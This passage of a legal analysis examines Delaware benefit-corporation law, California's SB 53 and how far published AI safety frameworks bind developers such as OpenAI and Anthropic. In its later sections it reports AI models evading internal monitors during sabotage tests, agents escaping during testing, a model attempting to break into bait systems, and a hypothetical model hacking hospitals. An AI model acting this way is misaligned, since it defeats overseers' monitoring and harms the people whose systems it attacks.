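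The Delaware State Bar Association proposed the amendments, according to the law firm Skadden (2020). They were part of a bill that also gave companies emergency powers during the pandemic. The House passed it 40 to 1 and the Senate 21 to 0 (Plural Policy, *HB 341*, 2020), and the governor signed it on July 16, 2020, six weeks after its introduction.

The lawyers who explained the bill thought the old rules had discouraged companies from becoming PBCs. According to JD Supra (2020), the form had "not taken off as some had expected." Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) reports that some companies had avoided it because they feared the two-thirds vote would put off investors who wanted to be able to sell the business later. Legislators had added the hurdles to protect stockholders, since a PBC's directors can put other interests ahead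 of stockholders' financial interests. As investors became more interested in sustainability, that protection looked less necessary.

The same bill also weakened the duty to balance. It made it the default rule that a disinterested failure to balance is neither disloyal nor in bad faith. Previously, a company had to write that rule into its charter for it to apply.

### Why a charity could not do the same

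Nevada and Delaware let a company give up benefit status without first notifying a regulator or getting its permission. The company files the amendment with the secretary of state, whose office records it. The company also keeps its property. xAI kept its computers, its models and the money it had raised as a benefit corporation, and could use all of it for profit from then on.

A charity's members and directors could not do this even if they all agreed, because its assets stay dedicated to its purpose. The Delaware Code also bars a nonprofit without stockholders from merging with a PBC, so the OpenAI Foundation could not turn itself into a business by merging with the company it controls.

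Musk relied on much the same distinction at his trial. William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, pointed out that all of Musk's companies, including xAI, were for-profit. Musk replied that there was nothing wrong with that, but "You just can’t steal a charity," according to Malay Mail. He had a point on the law, but xAI's quiet exit from benefit-corporation status made him a less convincing defender of other people's missions.

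Musk had also considered the benefit form for OpenAI. In 2017 he told the head of his family office to register a for-profit public benefit corporation in OpenAI's name "in case it was needed," according to *Musk testifies for a second day* (Delouya and Gold, 2026). If the founders had started OpenAI as a benefit corporation, with no charity, Bonta and Jennings would have had no charitable assets to protect in 2025 and therefore much less leverage over the restructuring.

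### Whether easy exit makes the form worthless

The argument against letting companies easily drop PBC status is that a promise means little if the people who made it can cancel it when it becomes expensive. A stockholder with enough shares may sue a PBC's directors for ignoring the public benefit, but a majority can vote to remove that duty for the future. An AI developer would face the most pressure to remove it when safety was costing the most money.

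The law firm Goodwin counters that a strict rule protects nothing if companies refuse to adopt it, an argument it makes about investors who want a way out. Veeva Systems gives this some support, since it was already listed when it became a PBC in 2021, soon after Delaware relaxed its rules. But one company's decision is weak evidence, and the law firms wrote their accounts as the bill passed, before anyone could measure its effect.

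Even if the old rules did put companies off, the two-thirds vote required to leave may not have been the main reason. Richards, Layton & Finger blame the buyout right for "severely restricting" conversions by private companies, few of which would risk having to pay objectors in cash. That right applied only when a company became a benefit corporation, so Delaware could have abolished it and still required two-thirds of the votes to leave. Investors might have objected, but they have since put enormous sums into Anthropic and OpenAI, whose charters restrict investors far more than a two-thirds vote would.

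The size of the majority also matters less than who holds the votes. xAI left under Nevada's strict rule, which was no obstacle once its shareholders agreed. The threshold makes a real difference when they are divided. Anthropic's founders, for example, have 50.1% of the company's general vote. If its charter sets no higher threshold, they could approve an exit by themselves once the board had proposed it. Under the old two-thirds rule, they would have needed this share of everyone else's votes:

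(66.7 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 = 33%

Anthropic's better protection is that its board would have to propose the change first, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. That protection lasts only as long as stockholders don't use their power to change the trust. OpenAI Group would also need the OpenAI Foundation's approval to change the mission in its charter. xAI does not appear to have had a comparable outside check.

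Anthropic also could not give up benefit-corporation status as quietly as xAI did. A listed company has to send its stockholders a public document explaining what they are voting on, so employees, customers and regulators would know about the plan before the vote. A private company has no such duty, but a legislature could create one with a simple rule requiring public notice a month or two before a benefit corporation gives up the status. The notice would give people who had relied on the company's promise time to object. It should not deter many investors, because the owners could still make the change.

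## Whether breaking a published safety framework breaches a charitable purpose or public benefit

xAI's stockholders had to vote before the company could give up its public purpose. Changing a safety framework is much easier. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the board could make changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, one of that company's two safety policies, its lawyers oversee updates and present the material ones to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "for oversight." Neither company has to ask its stockholders or a regulator first.

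A purpose such as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" is much harder to change than a safety framework, but it is too broad to tell a judge which tests a developer must run. A plaintiff who proves that a developer skipped a test has therefore proved only that the developer broke its own policy. To win under charity or benefit-corporation law, the plaintiff must connect the policy to something that binds the directors. The plaintiff could argue that the framework shows what the purpose requires, that a binding document incorporates it, that the directors ignored warnings, or that a statute obliges the company to follow it.

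### The framework as evidence of the purpose

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, opens with its mission and commits the company to developing and deploying its systems safely "to pursue that mission." An attorney general could quote this to show that OpenAI treats the framework as its way of carrying out the charity's purpose.

The framework's narrow scope also helps the attorney general. It covers only "severe harm," which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical, and the framework calls for "extreme caution" with models at Critical, the higher level. Under *Kirby*, a charity may not do something that poses a palpable and identifiable threat to its goals, and the developer's own description of such a threat is about the best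 evidence a regulator could find.

The directors would answer that courts defer to their judgment. *Kirby* protects a charity's board when its decision looks valid on its face, and Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute protects an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could defend. The directors could say that the skipped test was out of date, that another safeguard served the same purpose, or that a delay would have helped a less careful competitor.

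OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes an alleged breach easier to defend because it leaves so much to judgment. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends partly on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protections. It may do this only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. An apparent breach could therefore fall within this exception, although OpenAI would have to show that it had announced the change.

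Breaking a framework is more useful as evidence of how the directors made their decision. Before a release, OpenAI's staff must compile a report on what the model can do, and another on the safeguards if the model has crossed a threshold. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that advises top management. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons. If the directors approved a release when neither report existed, they would struggle to show that they were informed. A regulator can also use the framework to identify which documents to demand.

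According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, the scholars Helleringer and Möslein argue that as AI monitoring tools improve, a board that decides without them may no longer count as "reasonably informed." The article treats this as an academic prediction, since no court has adopted it.

### Putting the framework in a binding document

If a company's charter or an enforceable contract required it to follow its safety framework, a plaintiff would not need to argue about what the company's purpose implies. The California Attorney General's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI does not impose that requirement. It requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter but not to follow it, and it lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a release without obliging it to. The memorandum does not define the risk thresholds that the committee may override, so if OpenAI raised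 them, the new thresholds would presumably apply.

The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the SSC the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Loosening a framework looks like such an action, so the SSC may be able to veto the change. The *Frontier Governance Framework* provides only that staff will present material updates to the committee. If OpenAI's managers loosened a framework over the SSC's objection, a court would have to read the contract, which OpenAI has not made public, to decide which procedure applies.

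A stronger clause in OpenAI Group's charter could forbid the release of any model that fails the framework's conditions unless the SSC approves an exception and publishes its reasons. Stockholders could enforce this, and the directors could not defend a breach as a reasonable balance of interests. Managers could still weaken the framework, so the clause would also need to require the SSC's consent to amend it.

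Writing the thresholds themselves into the charter would be a mistake. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger, but the 2025 version handles it under other policies. A developer that had to amend its charter for each such change would probably write vague thresholds to avoid the trouble.

### Directors who ignore warnings

Delaware law also requires directors to make a genuine effort to learn about serious risks. This duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) settled the current test. Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore the warnings it produces, known as red flags.

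Either way, the plaintiff has to prove bad faith. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), that means a sustained failure of oversight or a "conscious disregard of known risk." Carelessness is not enough, so these claims are hard to win. But when one succeeds, the usual charter waiver of liability for careless decisions does not protect the directors.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. Contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell had killed three people. The company's managers ran a food-safety program, but stockholders alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and received no regular reports on the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the inquiry is stricter when a risk is critical to the company's business. The Court of Chancery later applied this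 approach to Boeing's board after two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

A safety framework, even one that nobody is bound to follow, helps a plaintiff who claims that directors failed to oversee safety. A developer that has published a list of catastrophic risks and its plans for managing them can hardly claim that those risks were peripheral to its business. The framework also provides for reports that should reach the directors. If the reports stop or the directors never see them, that is evidence that the company has no real oversight system.

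In a case over the July attack on Hugging Face, a plaintiff would look for evidence of what OpenAI's directors knew and how they responded. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that before the attack it did not monitor every training and testing run in which models used tools. It has since extended monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the directors had rejected full monitoring because of the computing power required, after a warning that agents were escaping, a plaintiff would have strong evidence of bad faith. If the matter never reached them, the question would be whether they had any system for hearing about it. There is no public evidence of what they knew.

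OpenAI's directors would point to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the framework itself as proof of an oversight system. That would probably defeat a claim that they had none, but it would not excuse them if they ignored a warning. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), an audit committee met and received its auditors' warnings but did not act on them. The court allowed the suit because a committee that exists mainly on paper does not protect the board from liability.

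OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article notes that companies increasingly rely on AI systems for the monitoring that boards depend on. OpenAI's directors now know that a model can get past one of the systems meant to warn them, which will make it harder for them to claim ignorance later. A judge may therefore expect to see that they asked what else would catch such a model.

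Oversight claims have two advantages for stockholders of a PBC. First, a stockholder with only a few shares could probably bring one, because the PBC statute's minimum holding applies to suits over the balancing duty, and oversight is a separate duty. The company would argue that this is a balancing claim under another name, and no court has decided the point. Second, directors who act in bad faith may have to compensate the company, and the PBC statute's protection covers a failure to balance interests, not a deliberate failure of oversight.

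In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that the duty also applies to a company's officers, who must watch for problems in their own area and report them to the board. According to the Stanford Law School article, this could make a developer's chief AI officer responsible for telling the board about bad safety results. A chief executive who kept a failed safety test from the directors would be easier to sue than the directors.

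A charity's board presumably has the same duty, since ordinary corporate law governs most of the duties of a Delaware charity's directors. The attorney general could enforce it. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, so any warning it received would also reach the charity.

Lawyers differ on how much to expect from these claims. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* argues that *Caremark* principles have "far-reaching implications" for American boards. *Operational AI Washing*, a law firm's paper by Coleman, King and Janvier, notes that Delaware has no final decision applying *Caremark* to AI governance failures, but considers the *Marchand* and *Boeing* rulings developed enough to guide boards. The Stanford Law School article is more cautious. *Marchand* concerned physical danger in an industry with established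 regulation, and Delaware courts have not automatically applied its approach to software. After a 2020 cyberattack spread through SolarWinds software, the courts dismissed the stockholders' oversight claims because the complaint did not show bad faith.

The cautious view seems right for most AI failures. The duty requires directors to try to find out about a danger and respond to it, so a board that read the warning, discussed it and released the model in good faith would probably win. The SolarWinds case also shows that judges are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk that no law required them to control. California now has such a law for the largest AI developers.

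### California's law on published frameworks

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous year. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with," and publish a framework. It faces a civil penalty if it:

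- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks, or about whether it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation was and cannot exceed $1 million. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For the smallest company the law covers, one violation would cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue:

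$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

For OpenAI or Anthropic the share would be far smaller. A developer interested only in money might pay the penalty and release the model.

Under Delaware law, directors cannot defend a deliberate violation of law by showing that it was profitable, or even that it served the company's mission. In a 2006 decision about the Walt Disney Company, the Delaware Supreme Court listed acting "with the intent to violate applicable positive law" among its examples of bad faith. Positive law is law enacted by a government, as distinct from a company's own policies. Before SB 53, directors could defend ignoring the framework as a matter of judgment. Now, if they knowingly let the company break the framework it adopted under that law, they risk breaching their duty of loyalty.

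The directors must have known about the violation, and SB 53 makes that easier to prove. A large developer must let employees who work on critical safety risks report dangers and violations anonymously, and must share these reports with its directors at least quarterly. If an employee reported in March that a required test had not taken place, and the directors approved another release in July without it, they could hardly claim ignorance. These employees may also go to the attorney general, and the developer may not punish them for it. This gives regulators some access to the developer's internal records, although lawmakers removed contractors from the protection.

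The Stanford Law School article cautions that a breach of SB 53's reporting rules does not by itself prove bad faith, and advises plaintiffs to treat it as one fact among several. That is correct when nobody told the directors about the violation. It would be a poor defense for directors who knew the framework's conditions and approved a release that did not meet them.

A larger weakness is that developers write the rules they must follow. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as thresholds, safeguards and outside testing, but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A company may also publish more than one safety policy and choose which one counts under the law. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that counts, and describes its better-known *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements."

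Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an almost identical level of cyberattack ability, Tier 3, but has no equivalent rule on halting development. In that document, OpenAI promises only not to release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. If OpenAI ignored the halt rule, it would violate the document that most people think of as its safety framework, but perhaps not SB 53.

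Bonta would still have an argument, because SB 53 bars large developers from misleading the public about how they manage catastrophic risks, even outside the designated framework. If OpenAI published a halt rule it never intended to follow, Bonta could challenge the publication itself. OpenAI could reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, a defense the law allows for statements but not for breaking the framework. Bonta's November complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, but its caption does not cite SB 53.

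### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that dropped the pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic amended its framework, which the law treats very differently from breaking it. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and continued working without adequate safeguards, a plaintiff could have compared its conduct with its promise, but removing the pledge left no promise to break. SB 53 lets a developer materially change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can therefore act on the new rules for up to 30 days before the public learns of them, and the law does not require the justification to be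 a good one. The publication requirement applies to the Responsible Scaling Policy only if Anthropic uses it to comply with the statute.

A stockholder could argue that without the pledge Anthropic is no longer pursuing the "responsible development" promised in its charter. The directors could answer that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace, which would be worse for humanity in the long run. A sensible person can believe that, so a Delaware judge would almost certainly accept it.

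Weakening the policy could still cause more harm than breaching it once, because a single breach endangers people with one model, while a weaker policy applies to every later model. The law treats the breach more severely because judges can recognize a broken promise more easily than a bad policy.

An amendment would be easier to challenge if the directors had made it to get a particular model released. If a board deleted a test the day after a model failed it, and the company released the model a day later, the timing would suggest that the directors had not considered whether the test was useful. A court might then ask whether they had informed themselves. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic made its change to get a particular model released.

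OpenAI has also loosened its rules. Its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below for risk after safeguards. The 2025 version lets work on a Critical model continue once OpenAI has specified and put in place adequate safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the new levels as a simplification that ties each threshold to specific commitments. The new rule is more practical because a developer can meet it by building better protections, but OpenAI now decides for itself which protections are good enough.

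### OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, two days after announcing the rating.

The rating did not forbid a release, because the *Preparedness Framework* allows one if the safeguards are sufficient. The framework also sets several other conditions, and OpenAI's record of meeting them is mixed.

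| What the framework provides | What OpenAI did | What a critic could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | On August 7 it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls | Whether all work on Astra should have stopped |
| OpenAI "expects" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | On August 18 it said it would revise the framework; the September announcements mention no new version | Whether it should have waited for the revision |
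| Safeguards must sufficiently minimize risk during development | It isolated test environments and monitored Astra whenever it used tools | Whether the safeguards came soon enough |
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimize risk before release | It trained Astra to refuse more attacks and limited access to its strongest cyber abilities | Whether monitors that Astra can sometimes evade are good enough |

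The first row is the most serious. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the rating 25 days later, and in between it continued some training and testing of Astra. It had also paused certain training for two weeks, but *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this as a response to the Hugging Face attack.

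OpenAI's best defense is that the halt rule did not yet apply, because Astra had no Critical rating in August. By September 1, when it received one, the company had worked out the safeguards. Alternatively, the controls it announced on August 7 may have been the specification the rule requires, in which case development could continue wherever they were in place. The framework does not define how detailed a specification must be.

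OpenAI's own description of its practice weakens the first answer. In the document it uses to comply with SB 53, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, "out of an abundance of caution." If it had done the same with Astra, the halt rule would have applied from August 7. OpenAI might also have given itself a reason to delay a formal rating, since the rating triggers the strictest rule.

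The framework doesn't require the update in the second row. OpenAI wrote only that it "expects" to make one, so releasing Astra first was probably not a breach. But the company knew the old version was inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework because models were approaching the thresholds, and OpenAI called for a broader approach that "extends beyond" the framework. An attorney general could ask why the company released its most dangerous model under rules it had decided to replace.

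The evidence on safeguards is better for OpenAI. In its tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks, with security systems nearby as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, also evaluated Astra's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

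These results leave some risk. About one request in twelve got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI relied on other protections to stop those users. The framework also requires the case for releasing a model to hold up even if the model can undermine its safeguards. OpenAI answers that the evasion occurred mostly when testers told the model to evade, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules on its own. That is reasonable, but it depends on Astra behaving in ordinary use as it did in testing.

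A lawsuit claiming that the Astra release violated the charity's purpose would therefore probably fail. The directors could show that OpenAI had delayed work, strengthened its protections and published the remaining weaknesses, and *Kirby* would protect a decision like that. A narrower claim about the work OpenAI continued in August would be better, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the Foundation's directors had knowingly allowed a breach of the halt rule. OpenAI didn't mention any decision by the SSC in its September announcements, so the SSC's minutes would be the first thing to request.

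### A release without a required safeguard

Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing a model with strong hacking abilities unless a monitor can stop it mid-task. The monitor keeps failing its tests. The head of safety sends the directors a memo. They spend ten minutes on it, note that a competitor is about to launch, and approve the release without changing the framework. A week later the model breaks into a hospital group's network, and the company pays $200 million to settle the hospitals' claims.

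The table compares two versions of this Delaware company, both covered by SB 53. The first is controlled by a charity with OpenAI's mission, and its charter has OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions. The second is a listed PBC that no charity controls.

| | Charity-controlled company | PBC without a charity |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Delaware's or California's attorney general, or possibly a director of the charity | Stockholders who owned shares when the board approved the release |
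| Proof | The charity's directors knew about the failed monitor, or never asked, and did not use their power to stop the release | The company's directors knowingly broke the law, ignored a warning or decided without the facts |
| Best defense | They honestly thought the release served the mission | They weighed the interests and reached a decision a sensible person could defend |
| Likely remedy | An order that the charity use its control to restore the safeguard; removal of directors in a serious case | An order suspending the release; repayment to the company if the directors acted in bad faith |

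In the charity's case, the attorney general must first show what the charity's own directors did. That is easier if they also sit on the company's board, because they would have received the memo. The remark about the competitor would then matter, because if it was about revenue, the directors broke the mission-only rule. They might say they feared that a less careful company would set the industry's standards, which is an argument about the mission. A judge would have to decide which reason was real, probably from emails written that week.

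The PBC's directors could consider revenue openly, so the same remark would do them little harm. A stockholder suing over the balance of interests would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the release, and the company's lawyers would stress the benefits to customers. The stockholder would have a stronger argument that the directors knowingly violated SB 53. They knew from the memo that the monitor had failed, and they had not changed the rule that required the monitor. If the court agreed, the directors could not defend the decision as a reasonable balance, and they might have to reimburse the company for some or all of the $200 million.

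Attorney General Bonta could seek an SB 53 penalty from either company. A judge could also order the developer to suspend access until the monitor works, because the developer runs the model on its own computers.

Much of the case against both boards would disappear if the directors had deleted the monitoring requirement on the morning of the release. The company would then not have broken its framework by releasing the model. It would have had 30 days to publish the new version and its justification, and the model would have attacked the hospitals before that deadline. The stockholder could no longer claim that the directors knowingly broke SB 53, and would have to rely on the warning they ignored and the ten minutes they spent on it.

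Deleting the monitor from the framework would weaken the attorney general's case less, because a charity's directors must serve its purpose whether or not the framework mentions a monitor. A memo warning of an attack is also evidence of a palpable threat under *Kirby*. The last-minute deletion might even help the attorney general, because it would show that the directors understood the problem. The directors would still get the benefit of the doubt if they had a plausible reason for thinking the monitor unnecessary.

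### Guardians who do too little or too much

Legal scholars have mostly asked whether the people guarding an AI company's mission will act, and have paid less attention to whether breaking a safety framework breaches that mission. The corporate governance chapter of the Harvard Law Review survey *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* expresses doubt that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic are well equipped to ensure safety. Its discussion of "amoral drift" comes out of a long debate over whether corporations can be made to limit the harm they do to others.

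*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* accepts that guardians of a company's mission may give in to founders, investors and employees who own shares, but argues that they may also do too much. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's mission. The paper contends that such guardians can be "worse than useless" because, at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, they endangered or harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

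If guardians tend to give in, a developer should make its framework binding so that they have to act when a model fails a test. If they tend to overreach, the SSC's power to halt a release that meets every threshold is more worrying, since no published rule limits it. A binding framework could partly address both concerns by requiring a halt when a model fails and written reasons when the SSC stops one that passes.

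Under that compromise, the tests may miss a danger that nobody anticipated, and a committee that had to justify itself to investors might hesitate to act on a suspicion. The July attack illustrates why the committee should be free to act on suspicion, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing what they could do.
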